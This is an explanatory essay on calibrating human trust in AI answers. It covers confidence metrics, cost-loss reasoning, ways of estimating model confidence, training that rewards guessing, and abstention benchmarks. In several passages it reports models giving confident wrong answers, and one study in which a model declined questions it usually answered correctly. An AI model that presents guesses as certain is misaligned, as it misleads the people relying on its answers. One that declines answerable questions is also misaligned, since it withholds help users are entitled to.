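# Calibrating Trust in AI Answers: Task Difficulty, Confidence Displays and Overtrust

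## What it means to trust an AI answer the right amount

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to what the system can do. Researchers studied it long before chatbots, in people who worked with autopilots and factory controllers. Anyone who asks a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) a question now faces the same problem. They have to decide whether to use the answer, check it or throw it away, often with no easy way to check it.

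Suppose a mathematics student asks a model for two proofs. The first is of a first-year textbook theorem, which the model almost always proves correctly. The second is of a lemma for the student's thesis, and perhaps half of the model's proofs on problems like it are correct. The lemma is near the model's capability limit, the range of difficulty in which its success rate on a kind of task falls from high to low. Both proofs are written in numbered steps and equally confident prose, so nothing in the presentation shows the student that the second is more likely to be wrong.

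Specialists also find it hard to tell when an AI answer is right. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran an unreleased model on First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems compiled by mathematicians, and published its attempts at all ten. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that feedback from experts suggested at least five attempts were probably correct. The company had also believed in its attempt at problem 2, and changed its mind only after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. For the next round, in June, the organisers paid experts, who spent two days grading the proofs. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reported that the best system got six or seven of the ten problems essentially right. The count was inexact because some proofs were on the borderline of what a journal would accept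 with minor revisions. Models have since improved and can solve harder problems, but a wrong proof can still look like a right one. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* described the models of the first round as "frequently wrong but convincingly confident". They would cite a known result as if it were stronger than it is, or make the fatal mistake deep in a tedious calculation.

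Readers have always judged writing partly by its polish, which was reasonable with human authors because a careful write-up usually took someone who understood the material. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that looking convincing is evidence of being true only to the extent that the two are correlated, and text generators can produce convincing text with almost no effort. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) compares three pieces of AI-assisted economic theory and finds that the one that looked most finished had been verified the least. Three documents are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that it can happen.

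### Trust, reliance and reliability

Most of the vocabulary here comes from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by two engineers, John Lee and Katrina See. About a quarter of the core articles in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) cite it. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is the user's behaviour, such as accepting, checking or rejecting an AI answer. Reliability is how often the system gets a given kind of task right.

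Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance because trust is not the only thing that determines whether people rely on a machine. In the model they adopt from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a user with a deadline in ten minutes may paste in an answer that they only half believe.

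Overtrust is trusting a system more than its reliability on the task warrants. In Lee and See's examples, pilots who trusted an autopilot failed to take over as it flew their Airbus A320 into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is the reverse. In their example, paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. People may forget that undertrust does harm because it rarely makes the news.

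In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK a series of AI predictions about skin lesions. Participants rated how much they trusted each prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was, and they had trouble telling the three apart. Ratings of trust are therefore weaker evidence about reliance than a record of what people did.

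Lee and See describe three properties of well-placed trust. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, and undertrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. If a system's success rate runs from 50% to 99% across tasks and the user's trust hardly changes, resolution is poor, even if the trust is right on average. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. A user with high functional specificity might trust a model's algebra but distrust its citations. A user with high temporal specificity would revise that opinion after an update or a change in the situation that affects what the system can do.

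The mathematics student can get the overall level of trust right and still fail on resolution. If the model correctly proves 75% of what the student asks for, and the student gives every proof a 75% chance of being correct, the student will undertrust the textbook proofs and overtrust the thesis lemma.

### Measuring a confidence signal

One remedy is to show the user how sure the model is. Machine-learning researchers have standard ways to grade such signals, and they use the word calibration more narrowly than Lee and See, for a property of the numbers a system gives out. A signal is calibrated if answers given confidence $p$ turn out right a fraction $p$ of the time:

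$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the example of a model that makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. About 80 of them should be right. They found that the large image classifiers of the time were more accurate than older, smaller ones but also more overconfident.

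With a language model, it is less obvious which measure of confidence to evaluate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists three candidates: the probabilities the model computes for each piece of text as it writes, the confidence it states in words when prompted, and behaviour such as hedging or declining to answer. One of these can be well calibrated while another is poorly calibrated. Users normally see only the text, so they have to rely on the stated confidence and the hedging.

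The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, compares the share of right answers in each bin with the bin's average confidence, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A calibration error of zero is perfect, though the result depends somewhat on where the evaluator draws the bins. More seriously, a model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 scores zero, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, but its confidence scores don't help the user tell which answers are right.

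Discrimination is the missing property: how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a friendlier description than its name suggests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and bet that the right one carries the higher confidence; the AUROC is how often the bet wins. Counting a tie as half a win, and writing $c^{+}$ and $c^{-}$ for the confidence on the right and the wrong answer,

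$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-}).$$

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Only the order of the confidences matters, so a model could halve them all and keep the same AUROC.

The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

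$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Miscalibration raises the score. Resolution, which here means how much success rates differ between answers with different confidence, lowers it. Resolution also closely resembles a property that Lee and See say trust should have. The uncertainty term depends only on the overall share of right answers.

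All this is cheap to compute on tests that already have an answer key, and developers mostly do not publish it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense went through public reports on nine recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 among them. They found results on dozens of benchmarks and no calibration figures in any of the nine. (They offer this as an illustration and allow that they may have missed isolated cases.)

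A confidence signal can also score well on today's model without tracking what that particular version of the model knows. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with questions that one snapshot of a model answers correctly and another snapshot, from a different stage of training, gets wrong. A signal that has only learned which questions tend to be hard doesn't help here, because the question is the same for both snapshots. For one model on *Jeopardy* questions, a signal based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer reached an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set but only 0.760 on the questions where the snapshots differed. Some of the signal's apparent ability to track what the model knows may therefore come from information about the questions.

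### What a good signal is worth

Take 100 answers, of which 80 are right. An error that the user fails to catch costs 200 (in minutes, euros or whatever the user cares about). A check costs 20 and catches every error. If the chance that an answer is right is $p$, using it unchecked costs $200(1-p)$ on average, so checking pays when

$$200(1-p) > 20, \quad \text{that is, when } p < 0.9.$$

Meteorologists call this the cost-loss model, with a frost or storm in place of the wrong answer. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) traces its use to the 1960s and treats protection that costs a tenth of the loss, the same ratio as 20 to 200, as typical for users of weather warnings.

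Now give the user one of three confidence displays and assume that he or she takes the numbers at face value.

| Display | Confidence shown | Answers checked | Errors missed | Total cost | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% for all 100 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 95% for 60 (57 right), 57.5% for 40 (23 right) | 40 | 3 | 1,400 | 0 | 0.126 | 0.78 |
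| C | 95% for all 100 | 0 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.15 | 0.183 | 0.50 |

Displays A and B are both perfectly calibrated. But A is worth nothing to a user who already knows that the model is right four times in five, since that fact alone is reason to check everything. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this degenerate case, in which ECE is zero and AUROC is at chance. B points the user to the 40 answers that contain 17 of the 20 errors. The user pays 800 for checks and 600 for the three errors that slip through, and comes out 600 ahead of A. (A signal that picked out exactly the 20 wrong answers would bring the cost down to 400, so B captures well under half of the possible saving.)

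The AUROC for B is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. B's 80 right and 20 wrong answers form 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 969 of them and the two tie in 562, so the AUROC is (969 + 281) / 1,600, or about 0.78.

Display C has the same AUROC as A but leads to twice the loss, so discrimination alone doesn't determine how much a user loses either. Suppose a designer kept B's two groups but relabelled them 99% and 92%. The AUROC would stay at 0.78, but a user who believed the numbers would check nothing and lose 4,000, as with C. A user might learn that "92%" means "check this one", but only from a long record of past answers.

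How much this matters depends on the cost of a missed error. If a missed error costs 1,000, checking is worthwhile below 98% confidence, and a user with any of the three displays would check every answer. If it costs 40, checking is worthwhile only below 50%, and the user would check none. The user should treat B's two groups differently only when a missed error costs between about 47 and 400. A "check" or "don't check" label would use the wrong threshold for many users, whereas a probability lets each user apply their own. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a page from the US weather agency, argues for issuing forecasts as probabilities for the same reason.

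The user was right to accept the three wrong answers under B, because at 95% confidence a check costs more than it saves on average. Yet studies of human–AI decisions commonly define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and by that standard the user over-relied three times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that this definition combines two separate failings. It measures reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compares the person with a perfectly rational one who has the same information. Some loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and some from following it in the wrong cases, even at the right overall rate. A similar loss to the second occurs in the checking example if the user picks 40 answers to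 check at random. That user would miss 12 errors on average, at a total cost of 3,200, compared with 1,400 when using B to choose which 40 to check.

Real checks are rarely perfect, and the time they take is rarely fixed. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which looking longer finds more errors, and derives an error rate below which checking is not worthwhile. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, that rate is about 0.85%. In the same model, when drafts contain errors fairly often, a worker who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses 33.5 once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Overestimating the rate tenfold loses about seven minutes. This asymmetry comes from the model's assumptions, and Lijo's only experiment, which used an AI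 reviewer in place of people, gave results in the predicted direction. When told that drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate.

Sometimes no confidence display can make an AI tool worthwhile. *The Checking Problem* (2026) concludes that where checking an answer takes nearly as much effort as working it out from scratch, as in judgement-heavy work, the tool is not worth using if every answer is fully reviewed, however rarely it errs.

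The assumption that users take an AI's displayed confidence at face value oversimplifies their behaviour, but it is not unreasonable. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), people identified cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group of 42 saw confidence levels that averaged 80%, and only 11 of them recognised the AI as overconfident. Their rate of misuse, meaning adoption of wrong advice, was 41%, compared with 28% in the group that saw an average of 70%, which matched the AI's accuracy.

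### Four views of what trust should rest on

Most users of AI answers do not have display B, and researchers disagree about what they should use instead. One view is that the model should state its confidence in each answer, and that developers should train and test it until the numbers are both calibrated and discriminating. A second is that users should read the model's reasoning trace, the intermediate text it writes before answering, because they can spot a faulty argument by following the steps. A third is that users should judge the task before looking at the answer, by asking how often models succeed on work of that kind and difficulty. One yardstick is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A fourth view is that people under pressure will misread any of these cues, through automation bias (following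 an aid instead of looking for other evidence) or complacency (checking less than the failure rate warrants), so work should be arranged to make checking happen where errors are likely and harmful.

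## The case for having models say how sure they are

A user who asks a model a question usually sees only one answer. The system contains much more information: the probability of each word it chose and of the words it passed over, the answers it would give on another run, and the internal activations (the numbers that pass between the layers of the network) that produce them. Some of this information bears on whether the answer is right. Supporters of stated confidence argue that the system should report it, because the user lacks it and often has no other evidence about that answer.

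In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. A user who saw only one of these dates would have had little reason to doubt it, but the three together show that the model was guessing.

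Knowing what kind of question you have asked is often a poor substitute for knowing how sure the model is. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, all now old, on predicting one field of a record from the others, using 31 datasets from areas such as medicine and finance. For GPT-4o-mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in performance. The rest came from differences between prediction tasks on the same data, so someone who had checked the model on one medical question would have learned little about how it would do on the next.

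### Five ways to estimate confidence

The confidence estimate that takes the least computation comes from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. For a longer answer, one can average the probabilities of its tokens. But these probabilities measure how likely a particular wording is, so an answer that can be phrased in five ways has its probability split between them. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out a further problem with reasoning models. The model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it down, so the final tokens look nearly certain even if the reasoning was bad.

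Alternatively, one can ask the model to state its confidence, an approach researchers have studied since GPT-3. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested an early hybrid of asking the model and measuring its output probabilities. They showed a model its own proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. The larger models of the time were fairly well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. This was an important early sign that models contain usable information about their own reliability, but it is weak evidence about current models writing long answers.

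A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. It needs no access to the model's internals, so a user can do it by hand, though it takes several times as long. Deciding what counts as agreement is difficult, since "Paris" and "It's the French capital" mean the same thing but are worded differently.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, deals with this by sorting the answers into groups by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model can judge. If a fraction $p_k$ of the answers falls into group $k$, the entropy is

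$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Suppose ten answers fall into three groups of 7, 2 and 1. Then

$$H = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80$$

nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. Ten answers with the same meaning give zero, the lowest possible uncertainty, and they do so whether the shared answer is right or wrong.

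Repeated sampling has a real weakness, which is that it can't expose a mistake the model makes every time. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The right number is 1, but in ten trials it always answered 2 or 3. Ten answers split between two values have an entropy of at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69, so these wrong answers look *more* trustworthy than the 7–2–1 set above, where the seven may well be right. Repeated sampling is good at exposing guesses, such as the three birthdays, where nothing in the model favours one answer much over the others.

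The fifth method can, in principle, detect habitual mistakes. It uses many past answers, each marked right or wrong, to train a classifier to predict whether an answer is right. The classifier's input may be the text of the answer or the activations that produced it. The simplest version, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability. If the activations differ when the model is making a habitual mistake, the classifier can learn the difference. The method requires marked answers and, for a probe, access to the network, and what the classifier learns on one kind of question may not hold on another.

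Damani and colleagues compared several of these methods on one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, but first deleted some of the necessary paragraphs so that many questions lacked the evidence to answer them. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The last row of the table shows a version they trained to report its confidence, using a method explained below.

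| Source of the confidence | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Linear probe on activations | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Separate classifier model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
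| Stated, after confidence training | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training the model got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right, so its calibration error of 0.37, in the first row, is exactly what it would score by claiming to be certain every time. Token probabilities had the best AUROC on HotpotQA, meaning they best separated right answers from wrong ones, but they were far too high. The probe's numbers were about right on average but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. On unfamiliar tests every method was less well calibrated, and only the specially trained model separated right from wrong answers about as well as before.

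### Why training produces overconfidence

Models start out better calibrated. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, and it lowers its error by matching the probability it gives each continuation to how often that continuation occurs in context. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showing that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model generates answers and receives rewards.

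A calibrated model can still write many falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that models which predict text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions, and the 2025 paper extends the argument. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of such facts wrong. For someone whose birthday it never learned, the model correctly spreads its probability thinly over the calendar, but it then has to write something, so it outputs a date. A date that had a probability of 1% reads just like one that had a probability of 99%, so the text doesn't show how uncertain the model was.

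None of this makes errors inevitable. As Kalai and colleagues note, a database of answers attached to a calculator, with "I don't know" as the response to everything else, would never make up an answer. Later training could teach a model to do something similar. They argue that it often doesn't because developers train and grade models like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is still more than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up information.

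The argument explains why models keep guessing. It also predicts the result of Damani and colleagues' experiment, in which ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded only correctness. On the six unfamiliar tests, calibration error rose from 0.40 before training to 0.46 after, while accuracy barely changed.

### Changing what training rewards

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put a required confidence $t$ into the instructions for each test question and to set the penalty to match. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right then expects

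$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a required confidence of 75% a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints 2 for this case, but its own formula gives 3.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is then worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average and one with a 70% chance is worth −0.2, so the model does best by giving the first and withholding the second. At 90% the penalty is 9 points.

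The paper proposes including this rule in the mainstream tests that developers compete on, since a separate test of honesty has little influence if every other test rewards guessing. The rule also means the model doesn't have to give a number, because an auditor can vary $t$ and check whether accuracy on the answered questions stays above it. The scheme is crude for long answers, which can be wrong in one sentence and right in the other forty, and the paper acknowledges that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover everything.

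The paper had no experiment in which a model learned from the new scoring. An earlier attempt to train a model in nearly this way had failed, as the model's behaviour hardly changed with the required confidence. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, October 2026) traced the failure to a detail of the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model attempt each question several times, then rates each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose half the attempts are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". At a required confidence of 50%, the rewards are −1 and 0, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the ratings are −1 and +1. At 90%, the rewards are −9 and 0, the average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the ratings are again −1 and +1, because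 dividing by the standard deviation cancels the ninefold increase in the penalty. Most groups contained only one or two distinct rewards, so the model got very little signal that the required confidence mattered.

He and colleagues removed the division. Since the largest penalties would then have outweighed everything else, they also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, while keeping the break-even point at $p = t$. Across eight tests, a model with four billion parameters declined about 19% of questions when the required confidence was 10% and about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When it had to answer every question, it got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model with ordinary training. For a larger model, the two kinds of training gave practically equal accuracy.

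The method helped the model choose which questions to answer when it could solve a fair share of them, but did almost nothing when it knew very little about the subject. On problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, accuracy on answered questions generally met or exceeded the target, and as the target rose, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, a test of obscure facts, the larger model could answer only about 8% of the questions. It learned to decline more of them, but its accuracy on the rest fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points. The shortfall was about the same for the model with ordinary training, so the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable.

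Damani and colleagues had taken a different route a year earlier and trained their model to state a number. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the squared error from the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 10% loses 0.01, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81.

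Damani and colleagues prove that a model can't increase its expected reward by giving answers that are sure to be wrong and reporting zero confidence, even though this makes the squared error vanish. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. So the model should choose the answer most likely to be right and report its true chance of success. The proof depends on the penalty having a limit. With the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade probabilities, an honest fifty-fifty answer would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would receive 0.

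On HotpotQA, the new reward cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On a group of mathematics tests, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged at just under 73%. Most of the gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues instead prompted the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34.

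These are large improvements in calibration, with almost no loss of accuracy. The confidence scores are less impressive as a guide to which answers to check. Their AUROC on HotpotQA was only 0.69, slightly below the 0.72 that token probabilities achieved after ordinary training. On unfamiliar tests the average calibration error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so its confidences added up to more than 100%.

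More recent work still finds overconfidence in systems that look up documents before they answer. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.318 before its own remedy, with many wrong answers given at confidence above 0.8. It also documents the opposite fault, which gets less attention. The model declined some questions that it got right more than half the time, and occasionally nearly always, when it did attempt them. Rewarding "I don't know" indiscriminately would make this second fault worse.

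### What developers ask of their models

The two best-known sets of written rules for models both call for calibration. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic counts calibration as part of honesty when it tests a model against the constitution. In that summary, calibration includes expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low.

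Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which are more detailed, a model's expressed confidence should match its chance of being right. The model should convey this in ordinary language by default, but may use probabilities in technical settings or when the user asks for them. The Model Spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

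That ranking is incompatible with grading that gives "I don't know" the same zero as a confident error. But it doesn't show how much worse each outcome is than the one before, so a model can't tell from it whether avoiding one confident mistake is worth declining ten questions. The right trade-off for a pub quiz is wrong for a drug dose. The required confidence in Kalai and colleagues' scheme sets this trade-off, and training like that of He and colleagues would let the user choose it.

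### What current models do

Most published figures for the newest models measure abstention, or how often a model declines to answer. The most useful independent source is *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it because most tests reward guessing over abstention. A right answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and declining leaves the score unchanged. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a required confidence of 50%.

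Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current edition, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers right and a net score of 67. Subtracting the net score from the percentage right gives about 12% wrong, which leaves about 9% that it declined or only partly answered. The next table compares it with the most accurate models on two earlier editions, *AA-Omniscience* from the time of GPT-5.5 and a later one on which Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1. The "wrong" and "declined" columns also come from subtraction.

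| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The share of wrong answers has fallen by two-thirds, and the comparison probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Most of the improvement comes from models knowing more, since the share of questions they decline has barely changed. When GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 86% of the time. For Claude Fable 5.2, the best-scoring model of late 2026, the figure is about 57%, so it still answers wrongly more often than it declines.

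Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a rate of only 4%. That caution has a drawback. Three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 have the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Argon can't have scored above 64 and gets at most about two-thirds of the questions right. A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate if it rarely answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard.

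Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm an error does. Imagine a cautious model that gets 60% right and 2% wrong. If each wrong answer loses one point, it scores 58 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67. If each wrong answer loses three points, the penalty for a required confidence of 75%, it scores 54 and Fable scores 43. A user who can easily check answers might prefer Fable and one who can't might prefer the cautious model, but a single net score doesn't show them this choice.

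Anthropic reported the same trade-off in Claude Mythos 5.1, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. It therefore gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The newer model seems to have a lower threshold for answering, but no better ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Such reports are hard to compare across companies. The scores in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra are the maximum at any effort setting, according to a note in the announcement quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the model's technical report does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. A best score over several settings is of limited use to someone who wants to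 know how far to trust answers from the setting they are using.

Abstention figures also describe only one confidence threshold. They don't show how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones among those it gives. That matters more to a user who has to decide which of fifty answers to check first, assuming people use such numbers sensibly.

### Does skill at forecasting carry over?

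Forecasting is one field in which AI systems state probabilities and are publicly scored on them. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The scoring in such contests penalizes both misplaced certainty and needless vagueness. A system can't win by giving every event a 50% chance, so current AI can evidently produce probabilities that are informative and not badly calibrated.

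"This answer is right" is a claim with a probability, so a model that forecasts well may also be able to judge its own answers. Ren and colleagues offer some support for this. On tasks where a model predicted well, its confidence also tended to be better at separating its right predictions from its wrong ones. The AUROC for spotting errors ranged from around 0.4, which is worse than chance, to nearly 0.9. However, the probabilities were often poorly calibrated, with a median calibration error of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama 3.1. On many tasks they were consistently too high or too low. These models are far weaker than the systems that win contests now, so the error figures may well be out of date.

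The models' confidence was most informative on tasks they were already good at, and least informative on tasks they did badly on, where a warning would have been most useful. This pattern may still hold after the figures are out of date.

Forecasting also differs from judging one's own proof. A forecaster's uncertainty is mostly about the world, and more news or a better base rate can reduce it. When a model judges its own proof, the misunderstanding that produced the error may also make the proof look sound, much as DeepSeek-V3 found two or three Ds in all ten trials. Winning a forecasting contest doesn't show that a model can recognize such errors. A direct test would be to have one of the winning systems answer questions with known solutions at several levels of difficulty, and compute the AUROC of its confidence at each level. If the AUROC stayed high at the level where the system gets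 about half the questions right, the case for relying on stated confidence would be much stronger.

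## The case for showing the model's reasoning

A confidence score can warn a user that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't show where the mistake is. A user who can see the model's steps may find the bad one, and can then reject the answer or have the model redo that part. The user can also catch mistakes the model makes every time, such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". If the model had written the word out letter by letter with a running count, anyone who can spell could have seen where the count went wrong.

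The argument for showing reasoning is strongest for proofs, because one bad step is enough to reject a proof. In *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) had ten reasoning models attempt 200 proofs at school and undergraduate level. An AI judge accepted 59.5% of the best model's proofs and about 14% of the worst model's. The failures fell into recognisable types, such as leaving out a case or applying a theorem without checking its conditions. In one failed proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro assumed the statement it was supposed to prove, which a student might notice even if they couldn't have written the proof.

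The steps can also show that a model had trouble. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to work out how many at bats a baseball player had in 1977. Early on, it gave statistics from memory and added "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated the same statistics as fact, although the model had found no new evidence for them. A user who saw only the answer would not have known about the earlier doubt.

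### What the user gets to read

A reasoning model writes out its working in a trace before it answers. The trace can run past a hundred steps, with dead ends and returns to earlier decisions. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) points out that training typically rewards the model only for a correct final answer, so it does not directly reward the model for making the trace accurate or easy to follow.

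Most people never see the model's reasoning trace. When Chen and colleagues looked at seven providers in March 2026, the apps of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed a summary, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the trace itself. A summary is easier to read, but the provider controls what goes into it, and it may leave out the step that went wrong or the "I'm not sure" that came before it.

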